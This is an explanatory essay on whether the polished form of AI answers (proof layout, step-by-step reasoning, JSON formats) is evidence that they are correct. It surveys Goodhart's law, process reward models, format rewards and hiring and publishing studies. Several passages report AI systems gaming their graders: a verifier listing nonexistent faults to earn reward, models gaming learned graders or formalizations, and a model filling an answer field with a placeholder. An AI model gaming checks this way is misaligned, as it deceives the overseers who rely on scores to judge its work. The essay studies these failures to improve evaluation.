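# When the expected form of an AI answer is evidence that the answer is correct

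## What form is, and what makes it evidence

People use large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, to produce proofs, computer programs and worked solutions. The results usually have the expected form. A proof opens with its assumptions and closes with its conclusion, code has sensible names and comments, and a calculation is set out in steps. Teachers and editors have long treated such features as signs of competent work, often with good reason when the author was human. Whether they should treat a model's work the same way depends on where its good form comes from.

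Two students try to prove that if n is a positive whole number and n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. The first supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so n equals 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. Squaring gives 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 in the first case and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1 in the second. Both are one more than a multiple of 3, which contradicts the assumption about n². The second student writes n² = 3x, where x is a whole number, notes that 3 divides n², rewrites the equation as n·n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n.

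Both students use ordinary notation, proceed by small steps and end with the black square that mathematicians put after a proof. Only the argument by cases is a proof. The other assumes the theorem when it goes from "3 divides n·n" to "3 divides n". With 4 in place of 3, the same lines would "prove" that n is a multiple of 4 whenever n² is, which is false for n = 2.

Both texts are real. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, showed them, along with two other faulty attempts, to eight American undergraduates who were learning to write proofs. The students could also answer "unsure", and at first 46% of their verdicts were right. After a second reading and much prompting from an interviewer who was also their teacher, 81% were right, but two of the eight students still accepted the argument with the missing step.

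Eight students is a very small sample, but Inglis and Alcock found a similar tendency in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, which recorded readers' eye movements. Beginning undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features than research mathematicians did. The mathematicians moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, presumably looking for the unstated reason connecting them. Experts do not always agree, though. Inglis and Alcock cite a study in which eight mathematicians judged the Seldens' four arguments and agreed unanimously on only two.

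The form of a piece of work is everything about it that an observer can establish without judging whether the work is right. For language models, this includes the answer format, meaning where the final answer appears and in what notation. An answer extractor, the program that finds the answer so it can be compared with a key, may search only for that format. Form also includes the layout of a proof, the style of code and the presence of visible steps. Correctness is whether the answer is true, the proof is valid, or the code does what the user asked. An observer can see that a line of a proof contains the word "thus" without judging correctness, but checking whether anything supports the "thus" requires that judgment.

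### How far good form should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{form})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{form})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{form}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{form}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

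The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as often the form appears with right work as with wrong work. Good form is a reason to raise one's confidence if the ratio is above 1, and it leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is 1.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Human authors | A model |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed proofs that are right | 20% | 75% |
| Right proofs with polish | 90% | 99% |
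| Wrong proofs with polish | 20% | 99% |
| Likelihood ratio of polish | 4.5 | 1 |
| Probability that a polished proof is right | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Probability that an unpolished proof is right | 0.03 | 0.75 |

For the human authors, the starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.5 gives 1.125, which is a probability of 0.53. Almost none of the unpolished submissions are right, so an editor with many submissions would do well to read the polished ones first. For the model, the odds start at 3, a probability of 0.75, and polish doesn't change them. Its polished proof is more likely to be right than the human's because of the model's record, not the polish. An editor would gain nothing by sorting the model's proofs by polish.

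Applying the human ratio to a model's proofs is a serious mistake. Suppose a reader knows that the model is right three times in four, which is odds of 3 to 1, and multiplies those odds by 4.5 because the proof is well written. The odds become 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93. The reader therefore expects about 7 errors in 100 such proofs, when there are actually 25.

At the other extreme, no wrong proof can have the form. The bottom of the fraction is then zero, and any proof with the form is right, however poor its author's record. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, come close to this case because they accept a proof only if every step follows from formal rules. The reverse condition, that every right answer must have the form, is much weaker. It means that an answer without the form is wrong, but many wrong answers may have the form too.

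### Three links between form and correctness

A likelihood ratio is a bare statistic, and it can exceed 1 for quite different reasons.

Writing an answer in the expected form may help to make it correct. A student who has to write out both cases of the theorem must square 3k + 2 and look at the result. If the claim were false, the student would find out at that step.

Alternatively, skill may cause both good form and correctness. People who have written many proofs tend to lay them out well and get them right, even though the layout doesn't make the proofs correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Longer answers might be better on average only because informative answers tend to be longer. In that case, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

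The form may instead guarantee some property by logic. A program that a compiler accepts has no syntax errors, and a proof that Lean accepts follows from its premises. The guarantee covers only that property. The compiled program may still compute the wrong thing, and *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) points out that a valid formal proof may concern a statement that doesn't match the intended one.

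Just counting polished and unpolished proofs cannot show whether layout helped the authors or merely accompanied their skill, because the result could be 4.5 in either case. The difference becomes visible when someone starts deliberately aiming for a polished layout.

### Aiming at the form

The danger is usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

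Calling Goodhart's law a "law" is a little strong, because the effect of pushing a measure higher depends on how often the gap between the measure and its goal is extremely large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When huge gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mainly from cases where the measure and the goal differ widely. Pushing the measure further can then be useless for the goal, which they call the weak form of the law, or harmful to it, which they call the strong form.

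David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose 2018 classification *Embedded Agency* follows, separated four mechanisms of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, the sign tracks the goal imperfectly, so a person who picks the best-looking proof is picking partly for looks. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes outputs outside the range in which anyone had observed the correlation. In causal Goodhart, producing the sign does not produce the goal, as with the long answers. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the sign. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule corrects for it. That is true as long as the likelihood ratio stays the same. Under the other three, the ratio itself may change, and a reader who keeps using the old one makes the 0.93 mistake.

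Aiming at a measure can also do some good, and research on how people adapt to scoring rules separates improvement from gaming. *Strategic Classification* (2015) modelled such adaptation as gaming, meaning methods that break no rule but bring an unintended advantage. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) objected that some adaptation is real improvement, and gave a test for telling the two apart. In their main example, a software company screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company has caused improvement. If contributing is only something good engineers tend to do, applicants raise their scores without becoming better engineers, which is gaming. Formally, improvement is the average true quality after people adapt minus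 the average before. A rule encourages improvement if this difference is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

When producing the form helps authors produce correct work, aiming at the form improves the work, so this link survives. But once every author uses the helpful layout, right and wrong proofs all have it, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1. The benefit then appears as higher starting odds that a proof is correct. A form can therefore be worth requiring even if it doesn't help readers tell good answers from bad ones. The invented model may be an example, since it is right more often than the humans, but no more often when its proofs are polished than when they aren't.

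When skill causes both the form of an answer and its correctness, the link between them normally breaks, because an author can copy the layout without acquiring the skill. Miller and colleagues found an exception that depends on how hard the changes are to make. Let X be preparation, let ability Y equal X plus random noise, and let a visible feature Z equal Y plus more noise. A classifier rewards only Z, which is a symptom of ability. People may change X, Z or both, and the cost function includes a term, C₁₂, for how the two efforts interact. In this model average ability changes by exactly −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is −0.5, changing X and Z together is easier than raising Z alone, and ability rises by 0.5 even though the classifier does not measure preparation. If C₁₂ is positive, ability falls. For a language model, the counterpart of cost is presumably how readily training can produce the form with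 and without the skill, which will differ from one form to another.

A logical guarantee holds for the property it covers, however much pressure is applied, but pressure can move errors into the part the guarantee leaves out.

Miller and colleagues also proved that anyone with a general method for finding scoring rules that bring improvement could use it to work out, pair by pair, which variable causes which. Observation alone is not generally enough to establish this. A correlation between good form and right answers in an AI system's existing outputs is therefore weak evidence about what training for the form will do. Better experiments train a model for the form and then measure correctness separately.

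### Where the pressure comes from

A language model holds a very large set of internal numbers, its weights, which fix how probable each next piece of text is. In reinforcement learning the model writes several answers to a question and a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each answer a score, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less. The cycle repeats with the altered model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core of the adjustment as a product:

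$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

θ is the model's weights, and the right-hand factor is the direction to move them to make answer a more probable given prompt s. Ψ measures how good the answer was. The answer becomes more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The product doesn't depend on why the answer scored well, so whatever goes along with high scores tends to become more common, whether that is sound reasoning or a tidy heading. This is optimisation pressure, and which features it strengthens depends on the grader.

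Many requests have no answer key. For these, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. The reward model scores each answer. A difference of 1 between two scores means a predicted chance of about 73% that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. If the people who compared answers were swayed by good presentation, the reward model can learn to favour it too. Lambert describes the signal as "at best a proxy objective", and developers commonly limit the optimisation by adding a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

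An LLM judge is a cheaper substitute. The developer gives an existing language model the question, two answers and written instructions for choosing between them. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. They include a warning to ignore the answers' length and order, evidently because the designers expected both to influence the judge.

Mathematics and programming often allow a firmer test of correctness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that RLVR keeps the training objective of learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a verifier that returns 1 for a solution it classifies as correct and 0 for any other, and says that developers sometimes add a reward for format. Lambert notes that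 several well-known systems, including DeepSeek R1, received small extra rewards for using markers to separate their reasoning from their answer.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) writes the parts of such a reward separately:

$$R = R_{\text{form}}(\hat{y}) + R_{\text{acc}}(\hat{y}, y^*) + \lambda R_{\text{reason}}(x,\tau)$$

The question is x, the reasoning is τ, the model's final answer is ŷ and the true answer is y*, while λ sets how much the reasoning counts. Only the accuracy term uses the true answer, so the form term rewards a well-formatted wrong answer as much as a well-formatted right one. Training of this kind pushes the share of outputs with the expected form towards 100% among both right and wrong answers, and 99% in both columns is a fair illustration of the result.

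The reasoning τ is the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text it writes before the answer. Ordinary RLVR scores only the answer. A trace is useful to a checker only if the model relied on it and its steps are explicit and reliable enough to lead someone else to the same answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding the final answer guarantees neither condition.

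In process supervision, people or programs label each step of many solutions, and developers train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the labels, commonly 1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one. Lambert adds that a label concerns only whether the step itself is correct, and a step can be correct even when the solution is not on the right path. The method also relies on form, since the PRM gives its scores at the line breaks or other marks that separate the steps.

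Researchers and developers draw four conclusions from this. The first is that a required form improves the work, because a model reaches better answers when it must set out its steps or fill in a fixed structure. The second is that good form is now easy to imitate, so it no longer separates strong work from weak as it did when it took a human author real effort. The third is that form is evidence only where a machine has checked it against formal rules, as a proof assistant does. The fourth is that form is informative only while nobody trains for it, so developers should not reward the features they hope to keep using as evidence.

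## The view that a required form improves the work

People who hold this view argue that a language model will solve more problems if it has to set out its steps, and that its remaining mistakes will be easier to catch. Teachers who ask students to show their working usually do so to improve the work as well.

Part of the argument is that a language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Once the model has written that 17 × 6 is 102, it can use the 102 in the next line. If it has to answer at once, it must do all the arithmetic in the fixed amount of computation behind each piece of text. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) cites a proof that a model restricted to a finite set of output forms, with no room to reason, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle.

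In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words and reply in JSON, a notation that stores data in named fields. One field was for the reasoning and another for the answer. In the interface's strict JSON mode, the model always filled in the answer first, so the reasoning came too late to help, and it did much worse than when it followed written instructions to use JSON. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it could write freely, but 10% when the interface forced it to submit an answer with no working.

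A required field can also stop a model from skipping its reasoning. When Lee and colleagues gave logic puzzles to Olmo 3.1 32B, 16% of its free-form replies were guesses with no reasoning. A template with a reasoning field prevented this and raised the model's scores. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers left the guesses out of the comparison, so the template seems to have helped mainly by getting the model to reason at all.

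Written steps also let a grader locate an error. A grader who knows only that a twenty-line solution ends in the wrong number can't tell which line is at fault. On hard problems, most of a model's attempts contain an error somewhere, so the model learns little when another one is marked "wrong". It learns much more when the grader can say that the first eleven lines are sound and the twelfth is not.

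### What makes a proof quick to mark

An expected form makes proofs easier to check at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where officials called coordinators settle the marks for contestants' proofs with the leaders of the national teams. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, describes the job in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, written under the pen name vEnhance (2025). The problem he worked on in 2024 concerned a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. Most correct solutions were close to the official one, and the coordinators had worked out beforehand a pattern that every optimal strategy had to fit, so they could write a marking scheme before seeing any scripts. Chen read scripts from about three in the afternoon until one in the morning, and most earned 0, 1 or 7 points out of 7.

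The awkward scripts in 2025 were ones the marking scheme did not cover, such as a construction that was right except for a single value. In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a former team reserve said more generally that a clean proof along the expected lines is quick to grade, but coordinators must work out whether a messy one is valid. If part of the proof is missing, they also need a standard for how many marks to deduct.

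The marking was easy partly because the writing was tidy, but also because the coordinators had a known solution to compare with. A beautifully written proof by an unfamiliar route could still take a long time to check, and a proof of an open problem has no official solution to compare it with. The coordinator who started that discussion also complained that AI company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking for verdicts on their models' proofs. A quick look at a laptop can't replace real marking, which depends on confidential schemes, input from team leaders and discussion among coordinators.

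### The first experiments on step feedback

If steps are useful to a checker, it makes sense to train models on feedback about them. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares this with feedback on final answers alone. The DeepMind study used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

The researchers trained one version of the model on its own solutions, selected only for ending in the right number, and another on complete solutions written by people. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model trained on final answers. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions whose final answer was right.

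| Error rate | Trained on final answers | Trained on human-written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, majority vote | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Wrong answer, with reward model | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Right answer but a faulty step, majority vote | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| Right answer but a faulty step, with reward model | 12.4% | 4.4% |

The two versions look nearly the same if you check only their answers, but their steps differ a good deal. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

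The figures for faulty steps are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. For the 19.8% figure, both raters saw an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. For the 11.4% figure, those shares were 4.8% and 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap.

The paper's best-known result is a fall in reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this does not compare two kinds of feedback, because the 14.0% comes from an earlier and larger model, PaLM-540B. The model that reached 3.4% started from human-written solutions, and its later training used a reward model that had learned only from final answers. The best model trained with human labels on individual steps reached 3.8%.

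Uesato and colleagues found that a grader trained on answers agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. This may help explain how such a grader could teach good reasoning. They suspect that it found recognising a sound step easier than working out the answer. If so, written steps can help a grader even if it hasn't been trained to grade them. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

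At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) studied the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step* with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. They first trained a version of GPT-4 to put each step of a solution on its own line, intending to teach it only the format and no new mathematics. People then labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid step that was a poor idea. Labellers knew the final answer but had no model solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current process reward model (PRM) had rated highly, so that they would not waste time on obvious mistakes. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

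The PRM learned to estimate the probability p that each step is correct. For a solution of n steps, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the estimates:

$$\text{score}=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

Multiplying ten step estimates of 0.98 gives a solution a score of 0.82. If one of the estimates drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17, so a single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. Multiplying also penalises longer solutions slightly, since twenty steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.67. Using the lowest step estimate as the score instead made hardly any difference to the results.

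For each of 500 test problems, the process reward model (PRM) chose the solution it rated highest out of 1,860, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the PRM as the number of candidates grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. On the easiest problems in the main test, the answer-trained model got slightly worse with more candidates, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could rate above the correct ones.

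The large comparison was not entirely fair because the two graders were trained on different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large PRM in place of human labellers to train smaller graders on identical solutions, changing only the kind of label. The graders trained on step labels still did clearly better. This could also explain why Uesato and colleagues found that the two methods produced nearly the same number of wrong answers. The methods perform about equally with few step labels and many answer labels, but step labels give better results as their number grows.

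Every candidate in these experiments had one step per line, whether it was right or wrong, so the layout was not evidence that an answer was correct. The layout was useful because it let a grader read and judge each step.

Supporters also make a safety argument for judging steps. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Feedback on each action by itself does not reward the assistant for those later changes. Lightman and colleagues add that step feedback directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safety measures often reduce performance, but this one seemed to improve it. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped the method could be "both more performant and more aligned", but noted that nobody knew how far the results would hold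 outside mathematics.

### From steps to answers, and back to proofs

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a method that has a model complete a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 12 of 16 completions succeed, the last step gets a score of 0.75. This score measures how often a step leads to the right answer, not exactly whether the step is correct, so a false step like the line about two days in a day would score very well. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from the proof assistant Lean and uses them to train a grader that reads proofs in ordinary language. Such a grader is still a learned model, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that models can game it in ways that a programmed check of the answer had ruled out.

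*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the usual way to train models in mathematical reasoning was to reward a matching final answer, and it cites DeepSeek R1 as an example. R1's developers did not need people to mark each step. Within a year, models trained this way went from poor to near-perfect results in contests that mark only the answer. This is a problem for the view that good answers require graded steps. It is less of a problem for the broader view that a required form improves the work, because these models still wrote out long chains of steps before answering.

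The recipe worked less well for proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and on separate problems that required a full proof, which human experts marked from 0 to 7. Grok 4 scored 73.1% on the short answers and 18.6% on the advanced proofs, while DeepSeek R1 scored 60.8% and 3.8%. Some of the gap arises because the advanced proof problems were harder overall, but R1 scored only 29.0% even on the basic proof set. These are 2025 models, and a version of Gemini Deep Think from the same year already scored 65.7% on the advanced proofs.

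DeepSeek responded by grading the whole argument. For DeepSeekMath-V2, mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict this score. They noticed that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while listing faults that did not exist. They therefore added a meta-verifier to check that the listed faults existed and justified the score.

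The model that writes the proofs must follow each one with an assessment of its own work. Its reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z)$$

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high when the model's own score agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts its reasons. A worthless proof that the model accurately marks as worthless earns 0.24, but if the model claims that the proof is perfect it earns nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The format term is a gate, so an output without the required parts earns 0 however good its mathematics.

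Using a great deal of computation, the system solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the proofs. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the required self-assessment helped, as opposed to the verifier or the extra computation. They do show that developers can train on the quality of an argument written in ordinary language, which checking the final answer doesn't measure.

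### When the format gets in the way

The main objection is that a strict format can make the work worse, because the model has to produce valid JSON while solving the problem. Tam and colleagues tested five models on GSM8K problems, comparing answers in ordinary text with answers in JSON that had to follow a schema, which is a list of required fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 49.3%, with almost no parsing failures. Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but 60% of its JSON answers could not be parsed, so much of that drop may come from failures to read its answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost no accuracy. Strict formats sometimes helped with classification, where a model only has to choose from a list.

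Will Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, blamed the prompts. Kurt wrote it in November 2024 for .txt, a company that promotes structured output and so has an interest in the matter. One prompt for Llama 3 8B told it to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. When Kurt reran three of the tasks on that model with better prompts, structured output scored slightly higher on each (78% to 77%, 77% to 73% and 44% to 41%). The complaint about the prompt is fair, but the reruns are weak evidence that structure helps. They cover one small model, and the largest lead, four points, is about six answers on a test of 150 questions. Kurt's JSON template also put a reasoning field before the answer, so the model still wrote out its steps first.

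Lee and colleagues later ran a much larger test with ten models and four formats. They used a language model to judge the mathematics answers, because ordinary extraction missed correct ones and exaggerated the loss from formatting. All six models with publicly available weights did worse on average when they had to use a format. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, and software that blocks any text that would break the format added only a little. Most of the loss remained even when the prompt described the format in detail and gave examples, so poor prompts cannot be the whole explanation. Three of the four closed models, all fairly recent, lost little or nothing when they followed written format instructions.

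One of those three shows that a response can have the required form but contain no answer. When software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write valid XML, another notation with labelled fields, the model's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Fan argues that the cost depends on how much capacity a model has to spare. To check that long instructions were not to blame, Fan included a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. These are the average accuracies on 100 hard competition problems:

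| Model | Brief request for steps | Detailed request in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5, probably because their template had little more than a reasoning field and an answer field. Fan's template required several kinds of analysis, and Haiku often ran out of space before finishing. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even with four times the space. Spare capacity is a plausible explanation but hard to pin down, since Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate before the format was imposed. Even the stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder contest, a net loss of 7 answers in 133. Fan also cites a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so large losses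 are far from universal.

The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason first and apply the format afterwards. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% with no format. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in a second pass, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-pass method in which strict formatting begins only when the model writes a trigger.

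Postponing the format may lose some benefits, however, because a template can't guide reasoning that is already finished. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4 to 13 points higher with a template than without one, apparently because the template made them work through the constraints more reliably.

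## The view that good form is now cheap to imitate

People who say that good form is now easy to imitate are mostly thinking of readers who have to find the wrong answers. A tidy proof used to be a reason to take its author seriously, but now anyone can get one from a language model in minutes, whether or not the argument is correct.

In a January 2008 blog post, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how a busy reader can decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. His first sign is that the authors don't use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics. He estimated that this test alone "catches at least 60% of wrong mathematical breakthroughs", though David Deutsch and Lov Grover were among the few people known to have made real breakthroughs without TeX.

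The 60% is a blogger's guess, but it shows how such a rule works. If 60% of the wrong papers lacked TeX, the other 40% had it. Suppose 98% of the right papers had it too. By Bayes' rule, seeing TeX multiplied the odds that a paper was right by 0.98/0.40, or about 2.5. Not seeing it divided the odds by 0.60/0.02, or 30. So the rule was much better for rejecting papers than for accepting them. Aaronson warned that a paper could pass all ten tests and still be wrong.

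In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too and would emphasise the wrong things, which was a subtle sign of bad mathematics. "But AI has broken that signal," he says, because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

### Why polish used to separate good work from bad

Economists explain signs of this kind with a model that Michael Spence published in 1973. Suppose an author gains a benefit B if readers take the work to be good. Polishing it costs a strong author c_strong and a weak author c_weak, in time and effort. Strong authors will polish their work and weak authors won't bother if

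$$c_{\text{strong}} < B < c_{\text{weak}}$$

Suppose an author is willing to spend up to 10 hours organising a proof well, and that this takes a strong author 4 hours and a weak one 15. Only the strong author will do it, so readers can treat good organisation as a sign of a strong author, even though it doesn't by itself show that the proof is correct. If a language model cuts the time to a few minutes for both, both will submit well-organised proofs, and readers can no longer use organisation to tell them apart.

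Polish distinguishes strong authors from weak ones only if weak authors find it harder to produce. If a journal charged every author a fee equivalent to 5 hours' work, both groups would still pay it, and if the fee were equivalent to 12 hours, neither would. Charging everyone the same fee, whatever its size, would therefore not make polish a sign of a strong author again.

### Hiring after writing became cheap

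The most detailed evidence comes from hiring, where an employer eventually finds out whether the worker could do the job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small projects and workers reply with a short written proposal and a price. An employer may get around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and used click records to see how long the worker spent on the proposal. In April 2023 the site added a tool that wrote proposals automatically. The researchers could see which workers used it, but employers couldn't.

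Before language models, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Workers who put in more effort wrote more tailored proposals and were also more likely to complete the job, so employers had good reason to value tailoring. After language models became available, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had generally taken less effort.

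Galdin and Silbert also modeled the market before AI and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures don't measure what happened to hiring after ChatGPT. Some of the change came from prices. More able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little besides price to compare. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%.

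Other experiments suggest that good form is still a sign of skill, though a weaker one. Columbia Business School reports that AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but mostly in the standard passages that matter least to recruiters. The improved letters didn't lead to more interviews. AI seems to impair readers' judgment more when they rely on the parts that a model can easily improve.

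### Complex writing in scientific papers

Researchers can't observe a scientific paper's quality as directly as an employer can see a finished website, so they need a substitute measure. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used publication as that measure. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. For those posted since 2023, they checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published them by June 2024.

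To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites, and then looked for the model's pattern in later abstracts. They measured complexity with the Flesch score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. This check matters because some preprints in the main data had only a few months to be published, while all the conference submissions had scores.

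The study still can't show that AI help caused the reversal. The detector covered only abstracts and probably missed authors who heavily edited the model's text. People who relied on AI in 2023 may also have differed from those who didn't. Perhaps reviewers disliked prose that sounded like ChatGPT, in which case the result reflects their taste more than the quality of the research.

If the reversal is real, complex writing can still be informative. A reader who knows that a paper is AI-assisted could treat long words and sentences as a mild warning. For a reader who doesn't know whether a paper is AI-assisted, the opposite relations in the two kinds of paper partly cancel out.

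Even before AI, good English was an unreliable sign of good research. Native speakers could write it with less effort, however good or bad their research was, so readers sometimes mistook fluency for quality. Authors who adopted AI went on to post 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository, and the increase reached 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

### Confident answers to hard questions

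Language models can easily copy the conventional layout and formal tone of a legal judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, got satisfactory marks on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the other written part, which required them to write a judgment on a set of facts. The researchers blame invented material, wrong citations of the law and weak arguments, all faults of substance. The results illustrate the gap between form and substance, but a single exam with 2025 models is weak evidence of how often that gap occurs now.

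A test in mathematics comes closer to measuring how often polished answers are correct. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*, having kept the answers private. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that the team found AI models would produce a confident proof for every question, but only two of the proofs were correct. A proof nearly identical to one of those two already existed.

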